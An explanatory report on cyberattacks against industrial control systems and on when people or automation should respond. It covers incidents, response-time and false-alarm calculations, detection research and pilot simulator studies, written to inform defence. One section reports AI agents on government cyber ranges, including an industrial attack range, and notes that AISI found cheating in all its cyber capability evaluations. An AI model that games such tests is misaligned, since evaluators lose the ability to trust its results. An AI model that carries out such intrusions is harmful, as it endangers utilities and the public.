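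It is uncertain how close the refinery came to disaster. INL cites Dragos's belief that the attack on the six controllers could have caused major damage and deaths. In its own December 2017 report, Dragos was more cautious, saying that the safety implications were not yet known and that a plant shutdown was the most likely result of attacking a safety system. To cause physical destruction, an attacker would need to know the process in detail and find a point where no physical safeguard backed up the safety controller. This is a strong argument for keeping relief valves even in a plant with an expensive safety system.

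The refinery lost 17 days of operation in the two incidents, and an attacker who only wanted to stop production could do so by triggering a safety system. Dragos adds that even an unexplained change to the safety system can keep a plant closed, because staff can no longer be sure it works. After the June shutdown, people still had to find out why the safety system had stopped the process, but the engineers accepted a mechanical explanation and restarted the refinery too soon.

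### Whether staff can still run a plant by hand

Physical safeguards can prevent a flood or an explosion, but they often do so by stopping equipment, and somebody then has to keep services such as the water supply running. In November 2023, the control system at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, shut down and its screens displayed a message from a group calling itself Cyber Av3ngers. Staff ran the system by hand, and according to Menser, the city and three neighbouring townships continued to receive water.

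Menser attributes this kind of recovery partly to old equipment. Most US water systems are decades old and still have analogue technology underneath, which makes it easy to go back to manual operation. He calls this "only a temporary advantage", because new systems will rely on networked instruments and controls. Staff can't turn a valve by hand if it has no handwheel, and a motor drive that they can configure only through an application is little use if an attacker has disabled that application.

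Automation also removes checks that staff used to make without thinking about them. Lampe and Wright describe a pumping station where employees operate the chlorinator in person, though the utility is considering remote control. They ask whether anyone would notice, once nobody visits, that the chemical was running low or that the tank was empty while the screen showed it as full. Staff who rarely run equipment by hand can also lose the skill.

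The IT Nerd (2026), in *New report urges stronger OT security*, reports that only 15 per cent of respondents to a survey said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours. This figure needs some care because the article takes it from a report that the Operational Technology Cybersecurity Coalition published on 17 November 2026, which in turn cites the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training and research organisation.

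The IT Nerd article gives neither the year of the survey nor the number of respondents. *New SANS Report Warns of Rising Gap* (SANS Institute, 2025) announced a study based on a survey of more than 330 industrial security professionals. If the figure came from that group, 15 per cent would be about 50 people, but the IT Nerd article doesn't link it to that survey. The word "fully" also matters, because a utility that could supply most of its customers by hand for a week would not count.

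Other SANS results suggest that the problem is real, even if the exact percentage is uncertain. According to the SANS Institute, only 56 per cent of organisations in 2023 had a documented and exercised plan for running their industrial systems by hand or at reduced capacity during a cyber incident. In the institute's *SANS 2025 State of ICS/OT Security Survey* (2025), nearly 20 per cent of incidents took more than a month to remediate. A plant may get its automatic controls back before investigators finish their work, but 48 hours of manual operation leaves little margin if repairs take a month.

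Staffing is often the main constraint. Lampe and Wright's utility has a contract that would let it staff manual operation for up to two weeks, after which it would need emergency workers. Wright and Lampe's fictional utility has employees who know how to run the stations by hand, but some stations are one or two hours' drive away. It could accept an outage of less than a day, but not damage to equipment it can't afford to replace. For such a utility, a timer relay that protects the pump may be worth more than a faster alarm.

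At the example water plant, a full cycle of filling from 60 to 90 per cent and draining back takes six and a quarter hours. An operator running the pump by hand would have to switch it nearly eight times a day, at all hours. Covering the plant around the clock takes 21 eight-hour shifts a week, more than four people's work, but the plant has only one person on call at night. APWA's slides describe a utility that worked out in advance which procedures and resources it would need to run without automation. For this plant, the cheapest solution might be to add a second float switch that starts the inlet and dosing pumps together at 60 per cent, and to lower the existing switch so that it stops both at 90. The operator could then disconnect the controller and leave the plant unattended.

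## Whether a person has time to decide

A utility can't fit a physical safeguard to every hazard. Where it relies on a person instead, that person has to finish before the harm occurs:

detection time + decision time + action time < time to harm

Detection time runs from the start of the physical effect until software or a person notices that something is wrong. Decision time covers reaching the operator, working out the cause and choosing a response. Action time runs from that choice until the equipment has responded. If these three times add up to more than the time to harm, a response that needs prior approval will come too late to prevent the harm, however capable the operator is. A person has time to decide if the total is shorter, but may still choose the wrong response.

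### The condition at the water plant

Suppose an attacker orders the inlet pump to start when the example tank is 80 per cent full and the town is drawing 50 cubic metres an hour. The tank has 100 cubic metres of free space and gains 50 an hour, so it would overflow in 120 minutes. Monitoring software takes 10 minutes to detect the attack, reaching the operator and getting her decision takes 30, and stopping the pump takes her another 15. The pump therefore stops after 55 minutes, 65 minutes before the overflow.

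The same 55 minutes would be too long for the stuck level reading described earlier, which leaves only 50 minutes before the overflow. The operator would stop the pump five minutes after the overflow began, with about 5 cubic metres of water on the ground. So even a single pump can't be permanently assigned to either people or software.

Now suppose the attacker cuts off the water supply to the inlet pump, and three minutes of running dry damages the pump. Detection alone takes longer than that, so a faster phone call wouldn't help. The pump needs an automatic trip that cuts its power after a few seconds without flow. A mistaken trip would be easy to undo.

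The utility should calculate this total for a night when the operator is slow to respond. If the operator usually answers within 30 minutes but once took 100, the total that night would have been 125 minutes and the tank would have overflowed.

It can also lengthen the time to harm. If the pump normally stopped at 80 per cent instead of 90, a stuck reading would leave 100 minutes before harm, and the operator would have 45 to spare. But the town would have 50 cubic metres less water in storage, which is an hour and a quarter's supply.

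### Time scales of real equipment

On a power grid, harm can occur in a fraction of a second. Protective relays commonly detect a short circuit and open a breaker within roughly a tenth of a second. A generator that connects to the grid out of step can suffer damage about as quickly. Nobody can read an alarm in that time, so when attackers disabled protective relays at two of the Polish energy sites, no operator could have done the relays' job.

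A person has only seconds to respond to an attack on a moving vehicle. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers almost 28 metres each second, so it travels about 56 metres if the driver takes two seconds to react to a false steering command. A remote supervisor would need longer than a driver who is already watching the road, because the supervisor would first have to find the right vehicle on a screen.

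Chemical processes usually allow minutes or hours, but the range is wide, even within one plant.

### How quickly a simulated chemical plant shuts down

Krotofil and Cárdenas (2013), in *Resilience of Process Control Systems to Cyber-Physical Attacks*, simulated the full Tennessee Eastman plant, a more realistic version of the process in the 2011 reactor simulation, which Cárdenas had also worked on. In the full plant, the reactor feeds a condenser, a separator and a stripping column, and unused gas returns to the start. The plant has 11 valves and 41 measurements, and it shuts down automatically if a pressure, temperature or liquid level passes a safety limit.

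The researchers falsified one sensor at a time, using the lowest or highest value that sensor showed during a severe but natural disturbance, so the forged readings were plausible. For some of the sensors, the table gives the time until the plant shut down.

| Falsified sensor | Reading forged low | Reading forged high |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor temperature | 1 h 48 min | 18 min |
| Flow of one raw material (feed C) | 21 min | 54 min |
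| Reactor liquid level | 1 h 30 min | 1 h 12 min |
| Flow out of the separator | 7 h | 6 h 30 min |
| Reactor pressure | 8 h | No shutdown, but higher costs |
| Flow of vented gas | No shutdown, but higher costs | No shutdown |

Across all 16 sensors, 24 of the 32 attacks shut the plant down. Three did so within an hour, six more within two hours, and the other 15 in two and a half to eight hours. Temperature is a particularly sensitive target because the speed of the reaction depends on it exponentially, and the valve that vents gas is too small to control a rapid rise in pressure.

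These results differ considerably from the earlier ones, which Krotofil and Cárdenas attribute to the simplified model being only moderately non-linear and using a different control strategy. The most extreme forgery of a low pressure reading took about 20 hours to endanger the simplified reactor but had no effect on the full model, where a milder forgery caused a shutdown in eight hours. An operator who spent a couple of hours investigating an alarm, as the 2011 researchers allowed, would have been too late for nine of the 24 attacks.

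The time to harm also depends on the size of the falsification. When the researchers forged the reading for the flow out of the separator at the extreme of the sensor's range, the plant shut down in eight minutes instead of six and a half hours or more. Operators therefore can't assign each sensor a single time to harm. An extreme reading should be easier to notice than a plausible one, but eight minutes is very little time to find its cause among 41 measurements.

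These are the times available to save production, not to prevent an explosion, because the simulation stops the clock when the plant's automatic limits shut it down. Safety in the model never depends on a person, but it would if an attacker had also disabled the shutdown logic, as intruders did in the campaign that the FBI and its partners described. The model also lacks override controls, which many real plants use to keep running, less efficiently, when a process approaches a limit.

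Interrupting an attack can help even before anyone has found the intruder. When Krotofil and Cárdenas forged a low pressure reading for two hours and then stopped for eight, the controller restored normal pressure within three hours. They suggest that operators might temporarily disconnect suspect equipment. In attacks that froze the pressure reading, the chance of an unsafe state was fairly low if the reading stayed frozen for less than 10 hours, and fairly high after 15.

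As at the water tank, giving the operator more time has a drawback. Keeping the reactor pressure at least 100 kPa below the shutdown limit adds about 5 per cent to costs, according to earlier work that Krotofil and Cárdenas cite. Some owners would reasonably refuse to pay that all year for extra time during a rare attack.

### Time inside the network

Intruders usually spend some time in a network before they affect any equipment, and people can use that time to respond even if the physical effect will be too fast for them to stop. Intruders were in the Saudi refinery's network for at least two months beforehand, and at some of the Polish wind and solar farms, four days passed between the logged login attempts and the damage. In four days, staff can cancel stolen passwords, disconnect a vendor's remote link or check that the safety controllers are locked. Most of these actions have little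 effect on the physical process.

Krotofil and Cárdenas expect attackers who want a particular physical result to spend time spying on the plant first. They found the consequences of their own attacks hard to predict, even with the full model of the plant. An intruder who picked a sensor at random might achieve nothing, and repeated attempts could raise suspicion.

But an attacker who will settle for any disruption can skip most of that. If a controller is open to the internet and has a weak password, the intrusion may take minutes. Taking the controller off the internet can extend that to days, which may help human oversight more than a faster alarm would.

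### What AI changes about attack speed

AI can shorten the time an attacker needs inside a network, but it can't make a tank fill faster. The water plant has 120 minutes to respond whether a person or an AI agent started the pump. Indirectly, though, AI might help an intruder understand a process sooner and find the attack that takes eight minutes instead of the one that takes seven hours.

The best public evidence on AI attacks against industrial targets comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for attack exercises. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two ranges, a 32-step attack on a corporate network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. In April 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview failed to complete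 the industrial range, called Cooling Tower, although AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking operational technology. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also failed, and no model had succeeded by then, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

Weeks later, in May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed Cooling Tower in three of 10 attempts and the corporate range in six of 10.

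This result is significant, but it doesn't measure speed, because AISI plots progress on the corporate range against the amount of text a model processes. The networks were also small and undefended, and the models started with access to them. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a recorded success may not always mean that a model did what the test intended.

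AISI's best-known trend is easy to misread for the same reason. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete, measured by the time a human expert would need, was doubling every 4.7 months. The corporate range would take an expert about 20 hours, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for advanced AI. The trend suggests that attackers will need fewer skilled people, but it doesn't measure how much time a utility would have to detect an attack or respond to it.

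If attacks need fewer people, one group could attack many plants at once, which could matter as much as speed. Norway's police security service (PST) says in its *National Threat Assessment 2026* that AI can help at every stage of a breach and reduce the need for human operators. Capable models are also becoming easier to get. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, performed about as well on its ranges as a closed model released seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a downloadable model might match the Cooling Tower result around the end of 2026.

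There is less evidence from real attacks. PST expected state attackers to use AI in a key role against Norwegian organisations during 2026. In late October, Norway's National Security Authority said that successful cyber operations had tripled in six months but that nobody had yet recorded offensive use of AI in the country, according to Європейська правда's *Норвегія заявила про високий рівень кіберризиків для національної безпеки* (2026). Investigators may have failed to recognise it, but the increase alone doesn't show that AI is responsible.

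Current models may also be easier to catch than skilled human attackers. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre considers the models' attacks noisy and fairly easy to detect. On *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks for testing AI attackers, models also left warning signs when the network had defences. They completed some realistic attacks, but their results varied greatly from run to run and they struggled with long sequences of steps after breaking in.

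If AI cut the four days before the damage in Poland to four hours, an on-call analyst who received an alert could still act, but a utility that reviewed its logs once a week would learn of the attack only after the damage.

### Four hours at a Norwegian dam

On 7 April 2025, attackers took control of a valve at a dam in Bremanger, in western Norway, and opened it fully. It stayed open for four hours before anyone noticed, according to WaterISAC's *Threat Actors' Breach of Norwegian Dam Cause Valve to Open* (2025). The valve released an extra 497 litres a second, or about 7,200 cubic metres in total, enough to fill more than 14 tanks the size of the example plant's.

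Nobody was in danger, because the riverbed could carry 20,000 litres a second. SANS reports that the dam mainly serves a fish farm and that officials think the attackers exploited a weak password on its web-based control panel. PST later called the operation unsophisticated and said it had limited potential for damage.

This should have been an easy case for human oversight under the time condition, because the river could have carried the extra water for much longer than four hours and closing a valve is not a difficult decision. But a person can respond only once she knows something is wrong. If detection took four hours in the 120-minute example at the water plant, the operator would stop the pump after 285 minutes. By then the tank would have been overflowing for 165 minutes and spilled nearly 140 cubic metres.

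It also took time to warn other sites. The owner discovered the attack on 7 April but did not alert the authorities until 10 April, according to SANS. In August, the head of PST publicly blamed Russian hackers, according to Reuters' *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April* (2025). Havtil, Norway's regulator for offshore industry, says that PST was also investigating a similar attack on a second industrial system and considered the two connected. The attackers wanted publicity, and Fortune (2026) reports that a three-minute video of the dam's control panel appeared on Telegram, marked with the name of a pro-Russian group.

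Havtil recommends sending logs to a central service that monitors them for unusual patterns, and practising the response with both security and operations staff. That would help with an intrusion like the one at Bremanger, but it may not be enough if the attacker replays recorded normal readings on the operator's screen. Krotofil and Cárdenas consider such replays one of the most dangerous attacks on a process. On a test system with a Siemens controller, they built a monitor that compares the values arriving from the process with those going to the operator's screen and raises an alarm if they differ.

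A simpler option for a small utility is to wire a float switch to a telephone dialler, so that the operator's phone rings when the water reaches 92 per cent. In the 120-minute example, the call would go out after 72 minutes, whatever the screen showed. If it took 30 minutes to reach her and 15 for her to act, she would stop the pump with three minutes to spare.

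## Whether alarms are reliable enough to act on

An early alarm gives an operator or a program time to respond to an attack, but responding to a false alarm may itself cause harm. Detectors usually make few mistakes per check, but they make so many checks, and attacks are so rare, that almost all of their alarms can still be false. Security researchers call this the base-rate problem, where the base rate is how often attacks happen.

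### How a good detector produces mostly false alarms

Suppose software at the example water plant checks for an attack every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day and 1,051,200 times a year. It raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of checks and catches 95 per cent of attacks. The plant suffers one attack a year.

False alarms per year: 1,051,200 × 0.001 ≈ 1,051

Real alarms per year: 1 × 0.95 = 0.95

Chance that an alarm is real: 0.95 / (0.95 + 1,051) ≈ 0.09 per cent

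The operator gets about three alarms a day, and roughly one in 1,100 is real. The interval and error rate behind these figures are realistic. Blakely (2026) tests detectors at the same settings in *Adversarial Process Disturbances at a Deployable Alarm Budget* and calls three false alarms a day "a small enough load to argue about".

One attack a year is a lot for a small utility. If the plant suffered one every 20 years, about one alarm in 22,000 would be real. An alarm is more credible during a known campaign, because the base rate is temporarily higher. If a government warning meant the plant had an even chance of being attacked in the coming week, the software would raise about 20 false alarms that week and one alarm in 43 would be real.

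### When an automatic response pays

Let p be the chance that an alarm is real, H the harm that a response prevents when it is, and C the cost of responding when it isn't. On average, acting on an alarm gains p × H and loses (1 − p) × C. Acting is better than ignoring the alarm if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

With the figures above, H must be more than about 1,107 times C.

That condition can be easy to meet when a mistake costs little. Suppose a needless stop of the inlet pump costs $10 of the operator's time. An automatic stop then pays if it prevents more than about $11,000 of damage. An overflow that floods a street might well cost that much. If a needless stop of only the dosing pump leads to a boil-water notice that costs $5,000, the attack would have to threaten more than $5.5 million of damage to justify an automatic stop. The same alarm can therefore justify one automatic action and not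 the other, which favours automatic action within set limits.

The formula also shows that false alarms matter more than missed attacks. If the software caught only 68 per cent of attacks, the required ratio would rise from 1,107 to about 1,550, but if it raised a tenth as many false alarms, the ratio would fall to 111. A utility comparing products should therefore ask how many false alarms to expect in a month before it asks how many attacks each product catches.

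Checking less often also reduces false alarms, as long as the error rate per check stays the same. With a check every 10 minutes, the plant would have about 53 false alarms a year and the ratio would be 55. That wait is acceptable for the example tank but too long for a pump that is running dry.

### Adding a person who reviews each alarm

Now suppose that the system does not respond to an alarm until the operator has reviewed it, and that she rejects 98 per cent of false alarms and accepts 90 per cent of real ones.

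| Arrangement | Attacks stopped per year | Needless responses per year | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.95 | 1,051 | 0.95H − 1,051C |
| Software, then the operator | 0.855 | 21 | 0.855H − 21C |

Software alone stops slightly more attacks than the operator's review but makes 1,030 more mistakes. It does better only if 0.095H is greater than 1,030C, so H must exceed about 10,800 times C. If H is between about 25 and 10,800 times C, the operator's review gives the best result. If H is less than about 25 times C, the plant would do better to ignore the alarms.

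This strongly supports prior approval, even though 21 of the roughly 22 responses the operator approves each year are mistaken.

The comparison also leaves out the burden of reviewing more than 1,000 alarms a year. If a review is as burdensome as a needless response, software alone is better than software with a reviewer at any value of H. The two burdens are similar for the inlet pump, since the operator has to wake up and look at the readings whether she is approving a stop or reversing one. For the dosing pump, a few minutes of checking is far less burdensome than a boil-water notice.

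Software alone can be the better choice if the operator responds too slowly. If H is 5,000 times C, software alone gains about 3,700C a year, while review by the operator gains about 4,250C, provided she responds in time. Software alone gains more once she is too late for more than about 13 per cent of attacks. If she is always too late, as she would be with the stuck level reading described earlier, she prevents nothing and still approves 21 needless responses.

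Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, developed a criterion for this kind of choice. It requires the probabilities of misses and false alarms for both the person and the automation, the losses from wrong decisions and the gains from right ones, and the prior probability of a failure. They mainly use it to decide whether a human or automation should detect failures, but they add that it can also compare modes of automation, as the water plant example does.

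The method judges each option by its average result. Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss other criteria, and a water utility might reasonably prefer one of them, because few managers would treat a small chance of poisoning a town as equivalent to many minor interruptions, even when the average harm is the same.

### Where the numbers could mislead

The calculation counts each false alarm as a separate needless response, but false alarms often come in runs. A valve that sticks for 10 minutes could trigger 20 in a row, and the software would stop the pump only once. If every false alarm came in a run of 20, the plant would have about 53 needless stops a year and the ratio would fall from 1,107 to 55. A vendor's error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the utility knows how the errors cluster.

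The operator may also be more likely to err when the software does, if both rely on the same falsified reading. And her rates of 98 and 90 per cent might not last through a year of almost entirely false alarms, since people can stop responding to warnings that are usually wrong. Researchers have studied this problem in pilots.

Independent evidence, on the other hand, is very valuable. Suppose the plant acted only when two detectors, each with the original error rates, raised an alarm on the same check. If their errors were unrelated, they would produce about one joint false alarm a year and catch 90 per cent of attacks. Nearly half of the joint alarms would be real, so H would need to be only slightly larger than C.

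Two detectors at the same plant are unlikely to be that independent. A burst main changes both pressure and flow, so it could set off a detector for each. Requiring both detectors to agree also helps an attacker, who can prevent the response by deceiving either one.

### Attackers who stay below the threshold

A fixed detection rate of 95 per cent implies that attackers ignore the detector. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) study an attacker who knows the detector's model, test and threshold, and always stays just below the threshold. The detection rate against this attacker is zero by definition. They therefore measure how far the attacker can push the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and compare that with the average time between false alarms.

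Another test used a room-sized water treatment plant, where a tank normally stops filling at 0.8 metres and overflows at 1.1. The attacker reports a level that rises more slowly than the real one, and needs a gap of 0.3 metres between the two to cause a spill. A detector that judged each mismatch by itself allowed large spills unless its threshold was low enough to cause many false alarms. A detector that kept a running sum of the mismatches, like the one that protected the simulated reactor, prevented any spill when its threshold was set to give a false alarm about every 170 minutes.

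Urbina and colleagues consider that number of false alarms tolerable. It amounts to more than eight a day, or about 3,100 a year, nearly three times as many as in the water plant example. An operator might put up with that if she only had to look at a screen each time, but the plant would hardly work if every alarm restarted a controller. The estimate is rough because it comes from eight hours without attacks, during which a detector with that threshold would have raised about three alarms.

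Detection was less effective against attacks on the water's acidity. A pH below 5 damages the plant's filters and pipes. An attacker could lower the pH that far without being detected in less than three minutes when the detector used a simple linear model, and in just over five when it used the best non-linear one. The better model therefore gave defenders about two more minutes, which is enough for an automatic valve to respond but not for an operator at home.

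An attacker who controls every sensor and actuator could do more damage, because the readings could match the model perfectly while the equipment did something else. Urbina and colleagues accept this limit. Even then, a float switch would still stop an overflow.

### Two contests at defending water systems

Designers often test their own detectors and may not think of the attacks an outsider would try. In *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* (2018), Adepu and Mathur describe what happened when outside teams attacked a working six-stage treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design.

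The detector uses rules based on the plant's design. For example, if the inlet valve is open, the flow meter must show water moving, and the tank level must change in line with the flow in and out. One version runs the rules inside the plant's controllers. The other, added for the second contest, applies them to data from the historian, a database that stores the plant's readings.

| Test | Attacks | Caught |
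|---|---|---|
| Designers' own test | 37 | 33 (89%) |
| 2016 contest, rules in the controllers | 18 | 10 (56%) |
| 2017 contest, rules in the controllers | 31 | 21 (68%) |
| 2017 contest, rules applied to stored data | 31 | 24 (77%) |

The drop from 89 per cent is less serious than it looks. Six of the eight attacks missed in 2016, including one that blanked the operator's screen, had no effect on the water while the teams were watching. In 2017, both versions caught every attack on valves, pressure and tank levels, the attacks most likely to cause a flood. Both missed all four cases in which attackers tampered with the connections between sensors and controllers, but these lasted only seconds, and the controllers kept using the last values they had received.

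Adepu and Mathur report no false alarms during normal operation since the 2017 contest, but they don't count alarms caused by faulty equipment as false. One of the plant's motorised valves sometimes opened too slowly, and the detector can't distinguish a fault like that from an attack.

Stopping the inlet pump makes sense whether an intruder or a broken sensor is about to cause an overflow, but restarting a controller or cutting off a vendor's access makes sense only if there is an intruder. A detector that recognises abnormal behaviour but cannot identify the cause is therefore a better trigger for automated actions that protect the process than for those that remove an attacker. Adepu and Mathur leave open what a plant should do when their alarm goes off.

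*Battle of the Attack Detection Algorithms* (Taormina, Galelli and colleagues, 2018) describes a second contest, which used simulated data from a town's network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. Seven teams classified each hour as safe or under attack. The winning program found all seven attacks and wrongly flagged five of the 1,682 safe hours. Another program also found all seven attacks but flagged 541 safe hours, almost a third of them.

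A contest's scoring can easily hide the base-rate problem. A program that declared an attack every hour would have scored 0.75 out of 1, and the one with 541 hours of false alarms scored 0.80. The organisers chose this scoring because they considered missed attacks worse than false alarms. But the network was under attack for nearly a fifth of the test. In a year with a single attack of average length, the same error rates would give the winner about 26 hours of false alarms and the program that scored 0.80 about 2,800.

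The winning team's result is good enough to justify many reversible actions. But the team had the same hydraulic model that generated the contest data, and water use in the simulated town was very regular. Taormina and colleagues warn that real water demand and an imperfect model could make the method harder to use. Hourly data would also be too infrequent to prevent the example tank from overflowing.

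### From a simulator to real equipment

A detector's performance in a simulation may not carry over to a real plant at all. Blakely compared 11 detectors on the simulated Tennessee Eastman chemical plant and on data from a real test facility that circulates liquid sodium. The facility's data came from normal operation, and software then altered them to imitate attacks, including slow sensor drift, small set-point changes and the replay of old readings. Both datasets had the same kinds of alteration, scaled to what was normal for each instrument.

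The table shows the share of altered moments that the best detector of each type flagged at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent. "Classical" detectors use older statistical methods, and "neural" detectors use neural networks.

| Imitated attack | Classical, simulator | Classical, real facility | Neural, simulator | Neural, real facility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow sensor drift | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% |
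| Control loop made unstable | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1% |
| Small set-point changes | 100% | 100% | 1% | 12% |
| Artificial oscillation in flow | 100% | 6% | 34% | 1% |
| Replay of old readings | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The classical methods did very well on most attacks, so a utility shouldn't assume that a neural network will do better because it is newer. But each figure in a column is the best result from several detectors, and no single detector achieved them all. A utility has to choose a detector before it knows which attack is coming. One classical method, which looks for sudden changes, rated a frozen sensor as less suspicious than a healthy one because a frozen reading doesn't fluctuate. Another caught the same attack almost perfectly by comparing the reading with its normal level.

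The example plant's stuck reading would be even harder to detect. A level of 70 per cent is normal, so a detector would have to compare it with the flow to find the mismatch.

These figures don't show how many attacks a utility would miss. A detector that flags only 6 per cent of altered moments may still notice a long attack. Another may flag every altered moment in data resembling its training period but miss some in other data. Blakely tested the detectors on a period that was also in their training data, so they could perform worse on future data. The two processes also differ, so the move from simulation to reality may not explain the whole drop.

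Even a detector that separates attacks from normal operation well needs a suitable alarm threshold. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026), a case study of one industrial detector, finds that better ranking of suspicious data does not ensure well-calibrated alarms. A utility should therefore set the threshold in a trial lasting several months, using data from its own plant and with the automatic response switched off. The number of false alarms in that trial would replace the vendor's estimate in the formula.

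### When the attacker wants the response

The discussion so far has treated a real alarm as a reason to act. In a provoked response, acting is a mistake because the response itself does the damage the attacker wants. For example, an attacker who can trigger a plant's automatic shutdown doesn't need any other way to stop the plant.

Suppose the water plant's software calculates the tank level from the flow meters and stops the inlet pump when the result passes 90 per cent. An attacker makes the outlet meter show too little water leaving. The calculated level rises past 90 per cent while the real level is still 60 per cent, and the software stops the pump. With normal demand, the town runs out of water seven and a half hours later. H in the formula is now negative, so a better detector makes the outcome worse.

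The two-hour limit on pump stops suggested earlier offers limited protection. If the attacker triggers another stop 10 minutes after each restart, the tank lasts just over nine hours. The utility could let the software stop the pump only twice a night and then require the operator's approval. But an attacker could trigger both stops at a time when they do no harm, then start the overflow once the software can no longer stop the pump without approval.

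An attacker can also choose when to provoke a response. Accidental false alarms can happen at any time, so their average cost is a fair measure of C. For a provoked response, the utility should use the cost at the worst time, such as during a fire, when the same 300 cubic metres would last only two hours. It should also assume that the attacker will provoke the response again as soon as somebody reverses it.

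Power grids face a similar difficulty. According to Urbina and colleagues, a sudden frequency change of more than 0.5 hertz can damage generators and will trigger protection that disconnects parts of the grid. In their simulation, a controller that corrects accumulated errors eventually cancelled out an undetected attack on the equipment it commands. But the temporary change could still be large, and that might be enough to trigger the protection. The operator can't just remove the protection, because replacing damaged generators could take far longer than reconnecting a disconnected area.

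Defensive software can also cause an outage when there is no attacker. If 200 utilities use the same detector and its vendor distributes an update that misreads a common type of level sensor, all 200 could stop their inlet pumps on the same night. The calculation for a single plant doesn't account for this, because it assumes that neighbouring utilities and repair crews are available to help. The vendor could reduce the risk by updating a few plants first and waiting several days before updating the rest, but the remaining plants would lack the latest protection during that time.

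Urbina and colleagues suggest judging an automated response by how a false response affects the process, not by the number of false alarms. The reactor defence described earlier did well by that measure because its false alarms left the pressure at a safe level. The same test can show that a response isn't worth having. If the water plant already has a float switch that stops the inlet pump at 95 per cent, letting networked software stop the pump too adds little protection against overflow and gives an attacker a way to cut off the town's water. The utility could let the software call the operator and leave the pump to the float switch.

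## Whether people notice attacks and decide well

The case for having an operator review each alarm was based on the assumption that she rejects 98 per cent of false alarms and accepts 90 per cent of real ones. Pilots are a good group for testing such assumptions because they practise emergencies regularly and have the final say over how the aircraft flies, and because researchers can stage attacks in a simulator without endangering anyone.

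### Airline pilots under three attacks

In *Safety vs. Security*, Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues (2019) tested 30 pilots who were qualified to fly the Airbus A320 or had been in the past few years. Each pilot made four simulated flights of about half an hour between the same two airports. The first was for practice, and each of the others included an attack on one safety system. On a real aircraft, an attacker could attempt this with false radio signals, because these systems don't check who is transmitting.

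The ground-warning system sounds an alarm when an aircraft is approaching the ground too quickly. In the experiment, the alarm to pull up sounded when pilots were about 500 feet above the ground on a normal approach. Twenty of the 30 pilots aborted the landing and the other 10 landed. Most of those who aborted described the choice as automatic. When the alarm sounded on the second approach, only one of those 20 aborted again. Eight landed despite the alarm and 11 switched the system off. In all, 12 pilots switched it off during the experiment.

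The collision-warning system announces nearby aircraft and, if one comes too close, commands the pilot to climb or descend, which the pilot must do within seconds. The researchers tried to trigger 10 alerts per flight with nonexistent aircraft, and 26 pilots responded by lowering the alert level. Fifteen of them kept the announcements but turned off the commands, and 11 ended in standby, which turns off both. On average, pilots first lowered the level after 4.5 false commands, and those who later switched to standby did so after another 2.8 announcements. Two pilots turned back to the departure airport.

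The landing-guidance system transmits a radio beam that leads aircraft down to the right part of the runway. The false beam led them to the far end, about two kilometres further on, so they were roughly 107 metres too high. Twenty-six pilots aborted the landing, at an average height of 930 feet and just over a minute before touchdown. The other four had a good view of the runway and landed anyway.

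After each flight, the researchers asked the pilots about safety and trust. The last column covers only the pilots to whom the question applied.

| Attacked system | Felt the attack made the flight less safe | Would trust the system later in the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Ground warning | 14 of 30 | 0 of 12 |
| Collision warning | 28 of 30 | 4 of 26 |
| Landing guidance | 19 of 30 | 1 of 26 |

These results suggest that a person's rate of rejecting false alarms can change. The pilots rejected a third of the false ground warnings on the first approach and 19 of 20 on the second. The water plant's operator might improve similarly, but she might also stop paying attention to the alarms. At three false alarms a day, she would have heard more by the end of the second day than the pilots' average of 4.5. The comparison is rough, since the pilots heard theirs within half an hour.

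The simulator ran on two gaming computers, modelled a larger Airbus, and had controls that did not match the real ones. Each pilot flew alone, although an airliner normally has two. The experimenter acted as a limited co-pilot and air traffic controller but gave no advice on decisions. The pilots knew the study was about cyberattacks, so they probably suspected an attack sooner than an ordinary crew would, but they did not know which systems would be attacked or when. Even so, for each attack, at least 27 pilots said they would do the same in a real aircraft.

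A more serious limitation for judging human oversight is that the attack flights contained no real emergencies. The experiment shows how often pilots obeyed false alarms, but not how often they would have ignored real ones.

### Whether switching off was a mistake

The pilots who switched off the ground warning had good reasons. They had already climbed away once and found nothing wrong, they could see where they were, and the alarm distracted them during a landing. Crews may disregard this warning below 1,000 feet if they are certain of their position.

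The collision warning is a harder case because it is the last defence against a mid-air collision. By the formula used earlier for automatic responses, if a collision is 10,000 times as bad as a needless manoeuvre, a pilot should keep obeying until fewer than about one command in 10,000 is real. Three of the four pilots who kept the full alert level reasoned this way. They suspected the commands were false but thought turning them off was too risky. But obeying every command is also dangerous, because repeated climbs and descents can injure people in the cabin and trigger alarms in other aircraft.

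Smith and colleagues consider it a fair balance to keep the announcements and stop the commands, so that the pilot still learns about nearby aircraft but decides how to respond. On this view, the 15 pilots who went no further than this chose better than the 11 who switched to standby and lost the announcements too.

The pilots' loss of trust in the ground warning may have been a bigger mistake than switching it off. An attacker on the ground near one airport can affect the warning only there, yet none of the 12 pilots who switched it off would have trusted it later in the flight, when they might have needed it. A temporary mute would reduce this danger. At the water plant, the operator could silence the high-level alarm for 30 minutes, after which it would sound again if the reading was still high.

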